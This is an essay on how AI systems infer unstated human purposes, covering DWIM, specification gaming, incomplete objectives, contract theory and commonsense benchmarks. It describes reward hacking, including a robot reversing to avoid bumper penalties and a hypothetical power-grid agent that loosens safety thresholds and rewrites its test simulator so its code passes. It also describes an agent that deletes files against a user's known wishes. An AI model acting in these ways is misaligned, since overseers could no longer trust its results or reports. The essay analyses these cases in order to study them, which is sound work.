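# Common Sense and the Inference of Human Purposes by AI Systems

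## What does it mean to infer a purpose, and where does common sense come in?

People rarely say everything they want. Someone who orders a taxi to the airport also wants to arrive before the flight leaves, with the luggage. Inferring a purpose means working out from a request what a person wants, including the conditions and limits left unsaid. This takes everyday knowledge that the request does not contain. Programmers have tried to give computers some of this ability for more than half a century, and the problem has become more pressing now that people give AI systems instructions in ordinary language and let them act.

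One early attempt to make a computer infer a user's purpose was DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes it in her December 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She learned to program on a machine built for the language Lisp. When a command produced an error, she could type DWIM and the machine would try to work out what she had meant, often successfully. Mitchell treats DWIM as a small-scale version of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend even when their instructions are ambiguous or mistaken.

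Warren Teitelman wrote the original DWIM around 1970. In *History of Interlisp*, he traces the idea to a night at a teletype with sticking keys. He realized that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have recognized what he meant to type without knowing what he was trying to accomplish, so he wrote a program to correct such errors. When Lisp encountered an unknown word, DWIM compared it with a list of words that suited the context and picked the closest. Each mismatched letter counted against a candidate, though less in a long word than in a short one, and a doubled letter or swapped pair of letters did not count at all. DWIM would probably change VONS to CONS, but it left CONZ alone because CONZ was equally close to CONS and COND.

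According to *Automatic Error Correction*, the chapter on DWIM in an early manual, its wrong guesses did no harm, because the user would have had to step in anyway. According to a footnote, a correction that set off something destructive would be an exception, but this had not happened yet.

Later it did, if the entry *DWIM* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, is accurate. The editor used at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto marked backup files with a dollar sign, so a programmer there typed "delete *$" to clear out old backups. There were none, so DWIM interpreted the command as "delete *" and began deleting every file on the disk. The programmer stopped it after about half a dozen files.

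As spelling correction, this was a good guess, because it was one character away from what the programmer typed. But people delete spare copies because they mean to keep the originals, and anyone who knew that would have rejected the guess at once. The manual describes DWIM's job as fixing errors that a stranger could fix without knowing the program's purpose. DWIM did this well, but it had no information about purposes to use when one mattered.

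### Common sense, purposes and grounding

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of things, people and customs that most adults share and seldom state. Researchers usually divide it into intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and social norms. Suppose the host of a dinner party asks a helper to clear the table and gives no further instructions. Intuitive physics is the knowledge of how objects behave, such as that a heavy pot placed on top of the wine glasses will break them. Intuitive psychology is the understanding of what other people believe, want and intend, which lets the helper see that a guest who has put down a fork to tell a story has not finished eating. Social norms are the customs of the place, which may include leaving all the plates until everyone has finished.

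Mitchell (2023), in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, describes such knowledge as a set of mental models of the physical and social world. These models are useful because they reflect the causes of events as well as the correlations among them. A person can therefore predict the result of an action, plan in an unfamiliar situation, or imagine what would have happened if the car had not stopped in time. Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge is innate. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has proposed a "core knowledge" of objects, small numbers and space, including the expectation that objects move along continuous paths and go on existing. Mitchell discusses the proposal in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her 2025 keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. She takes no side on whether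 the knowledge is innate, but counts it among people's basic concepts.

A purpose differs from a formal objective, which is a goal written so that a machine can score it, such as a reward function or a set of tests. In an example from Mitchell's 2022 column, a programmer wanted a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture, and connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalized collisions of the front bumper. The Roomba drove backward. This satisfied the formal objective but not the programmer's purpose, which presumably included undamaged furniture. Trying to add the missing conditions by hand soon leads to difficulties related to the frame problem, the old problem of telling a reasoning program what an action leaves unchanged.

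Grounding is the connection between a system's internal symbols or states and the things they are about. The term causes confusion because people use it in two senses. One is a link between words and things. A household robot has that link for "cup" if its camera and software can pick out the cup on the table. The other is experience gained through a body. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could AI ever truly understand*, ChatGPT can use the word "tickle" in a sentence but cannot feel the sensation. A robot with a camera might learn to recognize tickling reliably, and so have the link, without ever having been tickled.

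In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues make a related distinction between accounts of understanding. Some accounts require the right causal history, meaning that the system's model or ability came from contact with the thing understood, perhaps through training data. Others require subjective experience. A complaint that language models "lack grounding" can be right in one of these senses and wrong in another. This matters for the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols get their meaning.

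### How a large language model is made

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to follow instructions. The network has a vast number of adjustable values called weights; GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion. Mitchell describes the training in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). The network receives a stretch of text such as "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he" and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. "Grapes" should get a low probability, and "deserved" or "expected" a high one. A separate program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. It usually does this by reducing a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.6 for a probability of 0.2 and about 0.9 for 0.4. Training repeats this over an enormous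 body of text.

Grammar is enough to rule out "grapes", but choosing well between "deserved" and "expected" takes some idea of professors, students and grievances. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, has similarly argued that a network that predicts text well must be learning about the world and about people's hopes and motivations. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Common sense is an awkward case for both sides because people seldom write it down, yet a great deal of it still ends up in print. Mitchell, who leans toward the skeptics, grants that language at this scale captures an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds.

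An LLM trained only to predict text may continue a question with five more questions. So developers also train it on examples of instructions with good replies, and then on human ratings, in which raters compare several replies to the same prompt and choose the best. In the common version of this method, a second network learns to predict the raters' choices, and developers train the LLM to produce replies that the second network scores highly. The LLM probably gets most of its practice in fitting an answer to what the asker wanted from this training, though raters can reward only what looks right to them.

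The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program verifies the answer or runs the code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers can do this on a large scale because no person has to judge each attempt. But every such check is a formal objective, and few everyday purposes have one. Nobody has a program that can verify whether a helper cleared the table as the host wanted. This is one reason not to infer common sense from mathematical skill. Mitchell repeats an old dictum of the field, that for machines "easy things are hard and hard things are easy", in Quanta Magazine's podcast interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

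Chain-of-thought reasoning is text in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Reinforcement learning has made this text long and often effective. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or command line, that takes many steps toward a goal with little supervision. An agent that misreads a request can therefore do the kind of damage DWIM did to the programmer's files.

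A benchmark is a set of test items meant to measure an ability. Results are usually reported as the percentage correct, which can be misleading. Mitchell's essay cites a 2018 paper on a network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler.

### The claim that humanlike concepts come first

Mitchell argued in a 2022 column that before anyone can teach machines ethical concepts, an essential first step is "to enable machines to grasp humanlike concepts in the first place". She called this AI's most important open problem. Her claim still has to be tested against the rest of the evidence.

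Mitchell criticized a hope about inverse reinforcement learning, a technique in which a machine infers people's preferences from their behavior instead of receiving a stated goal. Researchers had taught simulated robots to do backflips by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. The writer Brian Christian thought it was a small step from teaching "backflip" to teaching "helpfulness" or "kindness". Mitchell thought it was a very large one, and used truthfulness to show why. People want AI systems to be truthful, but they also want them to hold back at times, to protect someone's privacy, avoid an insult or keep a person safe. The last step of her argument, which she leaves mostly implicit, is that a machine with no concept of privacy or insult cannot tell which cases are the exceptions, however many examples of truthful behavior it sees. Ordinary instructions have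 exceptions too, and recognizing the one to "delete the backups" requires knowing what backups are for.

The weak point is the word "humanlike", since a machine could perhaps sort the cases correctly with concepts quite unlike ours. Chen and colleagues describe a thought experiment with two programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up past observations in a table and gets 83% of a test right. The other uses the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It ignores air resistance and gets 76%. The first program understands falling better if understanding means performing well, but the second does if understanding means having the right internal model.

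Someone giving instructions ultimately cares about how well the system performs. But requests vary without limit, and a table can't handle a case it doesn't contain. So the internal model still matters, as evidence of how the system will handle requests nobody has tried yet. On this reading, Mitchell's claim requires machines to have concepts that pick out the same cases as ours, including unfamiliar ones, but not to think as people do. Researchers can test whether a machine's concepts meet this requirement.

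Mitchell's position has moved somewhat since the 2022 column. In her 2025 keynote, she reported a test of OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models on visual puzzles, each built around a simple concept such as inside and outside. When the models answered correctly, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other cases, the stated rule was either wrong or fitted the examples without using the intended concept. The model results are specific to 2025, but asking for the rule as well as the answer will remain useful for testing later models.

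In an interview for Riley's *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026), Mitchell said that making sense of the world and coping with novelty takes something like world models, and that LLMs did not yet have that capacity. She called herself "agnostic" on whether intelligence needs a body. In the podcast a few months later, she admitted that she "never would've dreamed" training on human language and images could go so far. She also doubted that real understanding is a single thing. A model may write a coherent short story and then fail in strange ways when asked about it, so it understands in one respect but not another. None of this retracts the 2022 claim, but it splits a yes-or-no question into several.

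### Having, applying and acting on knowledge

For inferring purposes, it is useful to distinguish between having the relevant knowledge, applying it to the case at hand, and acting on it. In a present-day version of the Xerox incident, a user asks an agent to free some disk space by deleting old backups, but the agent finds none.

The agent may not know that people who delete backups want to keep the originals, which a direct question would reveal. Or it may answer that question correctly but fail to use that knowledge during the task, and widen the search to all files. Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* gives a small example of the second problem, from a study by researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, since the smaller kiwis still count. Models did substantially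 worse when irrelevant details like this were added to problems, and it is hard to believe they didn't know that a small kiwi is still a kiwi.

Psychologists and linguists have long separated competence from performance in a similar way, and Mitchell recommends the distinction for AI. A competent student can perform badly by freezing in an exam, while one who has memorized the textbook's solution can perform well without understanding it, but will fail if the problem changes slightly. Benchmark answers can therefore overstate or understate a model's competence.

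Inferring a purpose does not guarantee acting on it. The agent's chain of thought might note that the user will want the originals, and the agent might delete them anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded it for freeing space. Mitchell's claim about concepts does not cover this case. A con artist, for example, understands very well what the victim wants but acts against the victim's interests. Mitchell also argues that intelligence and goals cannot be separated so easily, but that argument needs its own evidence.

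These failures also have different remedies. An agent that lacks the knowledge needs better training data, one that has the knowledge but doesn't use it may need to reason more before each step, and one that knows the user's wishes but disregards them needs a change in what its training rewards. Because the deleted files look the same in every case, researchers have to tell the failures apart by asking the system about the fact directly, then setting tasks that depend on the fact without mentioning it, and then checking what the system does once it has taken the fact into account.

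## Why does a written objective leave out so much of what people want?

A programmer scored a Roomba, roughly, on its speed minus a penalty for each bump of its front bumper, and it learned to drive backward. The programmer cared about collisions, but the front bumper could detect them only while the robot moved forward. Reversing at full speed therefore scored higher than any careful way of driving forward, whatever the robot hit. Mitchell tells this story in Quanta Magazine as an anecdote, without a name or a date. Mitchell also describes an image classifier whose suspiciously good results depended on how long each file took to open, which varied by class because the different classes of image were stored in different databases.

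Researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking, when a system scores well on a stated objective by means its author did not intend. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 anecdotes of surprising behavior by AI systems and report that large models trained on internet data still game their objectives. They distinguish flawed scores, which need a different reward, from loose environments, which need a loophole closed. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy. For example, either a new penalty or a rear bumper would have fixed the Roomba's behavior.

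Both repairs are obvious to anyone who has watched the robot reverse into a bookcase, but people rarely think of them beforehand. The reason for this is harder to see, and so is whether a longer objective would help.

### Wishes and brooms

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines the Outcome Pump, a small time machine with no mind. It resets time with a probability that depends on what has just happened, so the outcomes that remain are mostly those with a low reset probability. If the user sets that probability to 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times in 100.

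The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with their mother trapped inside. The device does not accept English, so the user scans a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. The device also has an emergency button for users who regret their wish, but its makers set the probability of a reset to nearly 1 in any future where someone presses it, so a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach it.

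Yudkowsky argues that the wish looked safe because people don't even consider plans they would find horrible. Blowing up the building never occurs to a rescuer, so the rescuer doesn't notice that the wish needs to rule it out. This seems to be the best short explanation of why objectives are incomplete even when people write them carefully.

Listing the exclusions afterward doesn't help much either. The user wants the mother to be alive, unburned, not traumatized, and in touch with her family. They would accept the death of the family dog if that were necessary to save her, but would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky grants that all these judgments have a finite description, but their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce them, is large. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In a note added in 2024, he says this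 claim is about what a machine would have to want, not what it could understand.

In the talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Nate Soares (2017) used numbers to illustrate a similar problem. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on long-term AI safety. The example comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. In the version of the talk on MIRI's website, the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Mickey's own scale includes those two scores, but also −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, and many others.

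Half the trouble comes from the missing entries, and the other half from the broom maximizing its expected score when it can never be certain that the cauldron is full. Suppose it puts the probability at 99.9%, and one more bucket would raise this to 99.91%, in case there is a leak. The bucket adds 0.0001 to the broom's expected score and subtracts nothing, so the broom would fetch it. On Mickey's scale, a bucket that raises the chance of a flood by even one percentage point subtracts 0.1, a thousand times the gain, so Mickey would stop.

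Yet incomplete objectives are common, and most do no harm. A thermostat's objective leaves out nearly everything people want, but a thermostat can only switch the heating on and off. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the text of an earlier talk by Yudkowsky, points out that if the only two outcomes were a full cauldron and an empty one, the broom's short score would favor the same outcome as Mickey's long one. The two scores favor different outcomes when the broom has more options, such as pouring forever. So the conclusion about wishes is too strong for weak machines, and how much an omission matters depends on how many things the machine can do.

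### What happens to the things left out

Soares quotes a remark by Stuart Russell, coauthor of a standard AI textbook, that a system optimizing some of the variables in a problem will often push the others to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this. They describe the world by a list of attributes that a person values, and they assume that:

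- more of any attribute is always better for the person;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another;
- each attribute has a floor, below which it cannot fall;
- the objective mentions only some of the attributes, and rises with each one it mentions;
- the machine improves the objective as far as the world allows, and has no other link to what the person values.

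It follows that if the machine ever settles into a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could reduce it a little, use the freed resources for something the objective mentions, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

For example, a program might divide 100 hours of teaching between test practice, *a*, and everything else, *b*, with an objective that counts only *a*. The true value of the teaching is √a + √b, so each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before.

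| Test practice, *a* (the objective) | Everything else, *b* | True value, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 70 | 30 | 13.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The program does some good up to 50 hours, and a school that judged it then would probably be pleased. By 70 hours the gains are gone, and after that the pupils are worse off than when it started. The damage also speeds up. Going from 30 to 50 hours adds a total of 0.3 to the true value, while the last hour moved subtracts 0.95. The objective rises steadily throughout, so the score doesn't show when the true value starts to fall.

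The harm in this example depends on the square roots. If the true value were 2a + b, spending all 100 hours on test practice would be the best plan, and leaving out b would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving the unmentioned attributes to their lowest possible values need not be bad. Their stronger result, that optimization can leave the person worse off without limit, needs two more conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall a very long way. Hours of teaching can't fall below zero, so the loss in the table stops at 10. But if b were a bank balance that could go into debt, and the true value were √a + b, then a = 10,000 and b = −9,900 would satisfy the same budget of 100 and give a true value of −9,800.

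The paper's example is a system that ranks posts for the users of a website. The designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. They score the system on the first two and knowingly leave out the other two because those are harder to measure, community well-being most of all. In the simulation, the true value rises for a while and then falls, whichever two attributes the system is scored on.

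One remedy in the paper is to make the machine hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but someone still has to tell the machine what to hold constant. Penalizing all side effects equally does not solve this. MIRI's *AI Alignment* gives the example of a machine that cures a patient's cancer and then makes sure the patient still dies, to keep the death statistics unchanged.

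The other remedy is for a person to revise the objective at regular intervals. In the teaching example, an extra hour of test practice is worth more than the hour it displaces until *a* reaches 50. Someone who checked at that point could stop the program or have it count *b* instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions bring steady improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. The person supplies the missing knowledge by noticing what has run short.

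In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied very capable machines whose objectives score outcomes, and how much a designer would have to write to make such an objective safe if it were fixed and there were no such visits. They imagine an agent that maintains a power grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer can patch either trick once somebody has spotted it, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

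Their theorem shows that the objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's preferences. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking whichever outcome is easiest. D measures the gap between the value the designer insists on and the value that would result from optimizing an arbitrary goal. D is divided by p because naming one good outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the designer has to list fallbacks, about 1/p outcomes in all.

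Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a realistic coding agent this could mean millions or billions of terabytes. That estimate looks too high, or at least depends heavily on how rare acceptable outcomes are. Suppose the designer requires a value of 0.5, where 1 is the best possible, and an arbitrary goal yields 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. Even if p is one in a billion, the minimum is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a designer could supply. The minimum reaches terabytes for each fallback only if acceptable outcomes are extremely rare. Picking out an acceptable outcome can take far less information than describing one in full, which may take terabytes.

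The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. An extension allows for groups of similar outcomes, but the groups are still independent. Human preferences, however, are connected. Someone who would mind a broken vase would also mind a broken lamp, a scratched table and a frightened cat, and common sense consists largely of such connections. So the result is best read as showing how hard it is to write an objective for a machine that can't carry a judgment from one kind of case to another. More encouragingly, the paper also proves that if the designer limits how hard such a machine optimizes, as with the thermostat, even an objective with very little information in it can do some good.

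### Why nobody can list the omissions

If a short objective is dangerous, people could try writing a long one. AI researchers spent decades on a related task, writing down everyday knowledge for programs to reason with, and they had trouble with very ordinary facts.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted to prove, by formal logic, that one person could get into conversation with another by telephone. To do so, they had to add a statement that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the phone book. This doesn't follow from the other premises, which leave open the possibility that looking up a number makes the telephone disappear. With *n* actions and *m* facts that might change, the programmer may need up to *m* × *n* such statements. For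 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could mean 100,000 statements, nearly all about facts that an action doesn't change.

Logicians later found much shorter ways to do this. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to write, for each fact, a single rule under which the fact stays the same unless one of a few listed actions changes it. This solved much of the technical problem, but it does not help with the broom, because a program could predict the flood perfectly and still have nothing in its objective against floods.

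McCarthy also named the qualification problem, the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs in order to work. In one of his examples, crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However long the list gets, anyone can think of another condition. McCarthy proposed a method called circumscription, in which the program assumes that the only obstacles are those its information implies. This is a sensible default, and people seem to do something similar, but it works only if the program already has the information that would reveal the obstacle.

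Instructions have unwritten conditions of the same kind. "Clear the table" means clear it unless a guest is still eating, a dish is too hot to hold, somebody is about to make a toast, and so on. The host could not list every exception, and would never need to for a human helper.

The most determined attempt to write common sense down by hand was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in Texas in 1984 and planned to spend about a decade on. The staff entered everyday facts in a formal language so that a program could draw conclusions from them. They soon had to divide the facts into separate contexts, because a statement such as "there are no vampires" is true of the real world but false in Dracula. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc held tens of millions of statements.

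Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville retell a story about Cyc in their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016). The system was processing an account of a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor. It had the fact that people contain no electrical parts, but it concluded that "FredWhileShaving" did contain some, and asked whether Fred was still a person while he shaved. Its fact about people was correct, but it lacked the fact that an object you hold does not become part of you. It is hard to think of writing that down until a machine gets it wrong.

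After almost four decades, Cyc had found some commercial uses but had not become the general store of common sense that Lenat had hoped for, and most of the field had turned to systems that learn from data. Its record does not prove that writing down common sense is impossible, but it seems hard to do as a list of facts, because using any one fact correctly requires so many others.

### Reading a request with Bayes' rule

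People manage with short instructions because the listener supplies the rest. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a simple model of how:

P(purpose | request) ∝ P(request | purpose) × P(purpose)

The left side is the probability that the speaker has a certain purpose, given the words they used. It is proportional to the probability that a person with that purpose would use those words, multiplied by the prior, which is how common the purpose is among people in that situation before anyone has spoken.

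A person who says "get me a coffee" could have the ordinary purpose of getting a cup at the usual price and trouble, with nobody hurt, or the ruthless purpose of getting one by any means, even if the helper has to snatch it from a stranger. Suppose people with either purpose would use those four words with a probability of 0.2, and that of every 1,000 people who want coffee, 999 have the ordinary purpose and one has the ruthless one. Multiplying the probability of the words by the share of people with each purpose gives 0.2 × 0.999 and 0.2 × 0.001. The 0.2 cancels, so the probability of the ordinary purpose is 99.9%, exactly what it was before the request. The wording doesn't help distinguish the two purposes, however closely the helper reads it.

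The prior can even outweigh the words. Suppose the person says "get me a coffee, whatever it takes". A ruthless person might say this with a probability of 0.3, while an ordinary person would say it only as an exaggeration, with a probability of 0.01. The wording favors the ruthless reading by 30 to 1. But multiplying these probabilities by the priors gives 0.0003 for the ruthless purpose and about 0.01 for the ordinary one, so the ordinary purpose is still 97% likely. A machine that had no information about which purpose was more common, and gave each a prior of one half, would reach the opposite conclusion with the same 97% confidence. Like the literal-minded genie in stories, it would understand the English but be wrong about what people usually want.

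DWIM's mistake with the backup files looks similar. Hardly anyone who is tidying up wants to delete every file on the disk, and a prior that reflected this would have outweighed the close match in spelling.

Circumstances change the prior too. If the only open café is an hour's drive away, most people who ask for a coffee would rather do without one, or at least want the helper to check first.

The formula ranks only the purposes that somebody has listed, so it can't add one that nobody considered. It also still depends on common sense, because a good prior over purposes has to reflect much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff tried to write down. But a machine might get that knowledge in a different way. If it can learn, from text or by inferring values from behavior, roughly what people who ask for coffee want, nobody has to list all the wrong ways to fetch a coffee.

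### How contracts get by with gaps

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with incomplete instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a machine's reward function to a contract with a worker. An ideal contract would specify what the worker gets for every action in every situation, but no real contract does. The parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and some things that matter can't be verified in court. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

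A reward function has similar gaps for similar reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable. They borrow a case in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later someone puts a vase in its path. The robot's reward depends only on the boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes will walk around the vase.

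The worker does so because the contract includes more than its written terms. Courts read implied terms into an agreement, drawing on law and custom, and both parties know this when they sign. A worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation, or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the ability to work out such terms a type of common sense, specifically common sense about which actions a community will punish.

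Whether breaking the vase matters depends on the setting, so neither a rule about vases nor a general rule to disturb as little as possible would be enough for the robot. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. The robot therefore needs some substitute for the worker's ability to predict how the people around it would judge an action in that setting. In terms of Bayes' rule, a community's norms can supply much of the prior, but not all of it, because norms belong to groups and the person giving the order may be the unusual one who wants the vase smashed.

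The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that it can be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by their pupils' test results, because a bonus for results leads teachers to put less effort into what the tests don't measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of machines may likewise do better to weaken or omit a reward for something they can measure well when they can't reward the other things that matter.

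The comparison with contracts is weakest on enforcement. A court acts after the damage is done, against someone with money and a reputation to lose, and a robot has neither. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest imitating guilt and shame instead, by lowering the machine's score whenever it predicts that people would judge an action wrongful. This could fill many gaps that no designer would think of. But the prediction then becomes part of a formal objective, and a machine that searches widely enough may find actions that people would condemn but the predictor would not flag.

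## What do tests of common sense show about language models?

Since about 2010, researchers have tried to measure how much common sense machines have. They began with multiple-choice questions that almost any adult can answer. Models can now answer most of these correctly, so researchers now debate how the models do it and whether they still can when the questions change.

### Four classic tests

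The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), two of whom helped build it, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. In its best-known question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the test-taker must say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "small" replaces "large". The test uses one sentence, chosen at random, from each such pair of sentences, so a trick that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the nearer noun, works only half the time. The rules also exclude pairs that word association can solve. For example, they exclude a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

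Such pairs are hard to write. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and researchers usually test on a set of only 273 sentences. For WinoGrande, a larger test of the same kind, paid online workers wrote about 44,000 problems. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the model has to choose which man has had terrible nerves recently.

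HellaSwag, from 2019, tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a description of an everyday scene. In one question, a woman walks up to a barbell, bends down and grabs it. In the right ending, she stands and lifts it over her head. In the wrong ones, she pulls it forward, pulls a rope attached to it, or "swings and lands in her arms".

PIQA, from 2020, tests physical know-how. Each question has two answers, and the model has to pick the one that would work better. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) gives the example of choosing the better way to cut a piece of glass.

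HellaSwag's right endings come from video descriptions and how-to articles, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Its designers chose the wrong endings by adversarial filtering, which keeps those that fool a model but not a person. For *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese version in a similar way. One model rewrote a wrong ending, several others tried the question, and the new ending replaced the old one if it misled them. People removed endings that were too hard for humans, and the cycle continued until the Chinese test was about as difficult for models as the English one.

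WinoGrande's filter removed whole questions instead. It trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and discarded questions that more than three-quarters of them got right, since those questions probably contained a statistical giveaway. About 12,000 questions remained.

Models nevertheless improved quickly on these tests. At the only Winograd competition, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions. On the 273 Winograd sentences, the best score rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% by November, close to the usual human score of about 92%. The best score on WinoGrande rose from 79% to 91% soon after its release, compared with 94% for people. When HellaSwag came out, people scored about 95% and models less than 50%, but GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 89% on a sample of the English questions. Researchers call such tests saturated because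 the leading models score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them.

### Passing without common sense

Kocijan and colleagues could have declared victory for the machines. They concluded instead that the test had failed to measure what they wanted.

One problem was that some questions could be answered by word association, which the rules were supposed to exclude. In one of the 273 sentences, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more than about repairing trees, so a program can answer without imagining the accident. Later researchers found 37 sentences of this kind, about 14% of the set. WinoGrande has the same problem despite its filter. One of its questions can be answered by associating "anxiety" with "nerves", regardless of what happened to Robert. Another mentions square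 tablecloths and then, in effect, asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. The filter also often removed only one sentence of a pair. More than half the remaining questions have no twin, so they lack the protection against word association that Levesque's pairs provided.

Models may also have scored well because test questions had leaked into their training data. The trophy sentence has appeared in hundreds of articles about AI, so the training data of a model trained on the web very likely included both the sentence and its answer. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who blamed the high scores on leaked knowledge, leftover clues and lax scoring, and found that scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these. Models at the time that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the correct explanation for their choice.

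The designers say their deeper mistake was to assume that because people seem to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a program must need it too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis about this in a 2011 email, predicting that clever engineers would find tricks for this one kind of sentence without addressing the larger problem.

HellaSwag had worse problems. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had a language model inspect all 10,042 questions in the set that researchers normally use, and compared a sample of its judgments with people's. The model marked 8% of the questions as having more than one correct answer, and about 1% as having the wrong answer listed as best. The main problem was the wrong endings. In 85% of the questions, at least one was absurd even when read on its own, such as advice to improve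 a car seat's color with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

Chizhov and colleagues then deleted the scene the models were supposed to continue and left only the four endings. On average, the models made the same choice as before 68% of the time. All ten got the same 18% of questions right without the scene. If they had been guessing, all ten would have been right on only about one question in a million. Leaked answers can't be the main explanation, because the models often repeated their wrong choices too.

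The scenes still help. Qwen 2.5 32B, one of the two larger models in the study, got 92% right with the scene and 70% without it when it could compare all four endings. Guessing would give 25%, so the model kept about two-thirds of its lead over guessing when it saw only the endings. PIQA has a similar weakness. Gemma 3 12B scored 86% on it with the question and 77% without, where guessing would give 50%. WinoGrande passed this check, since Gemma fell to chance without the sentence.

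Adversarial filtering probably made HellaSwag worse in the long run. It selected wrong endings that a model from 2018 rated as plausible, and a better model can identify them as gibberish. The same would happen to any test whose wrong answers are only as good as the model that wrote them.

Other commonsense benchmarks have problems too. Davis surveyed more than 100 of them in 2023 and, according to Chizhov and colleagues, found widespread problems with their quality. So a high score on one of the classic tests is weak evidence of common sense, though a model that failed them all would clearly lack some of it.

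### Changing the question

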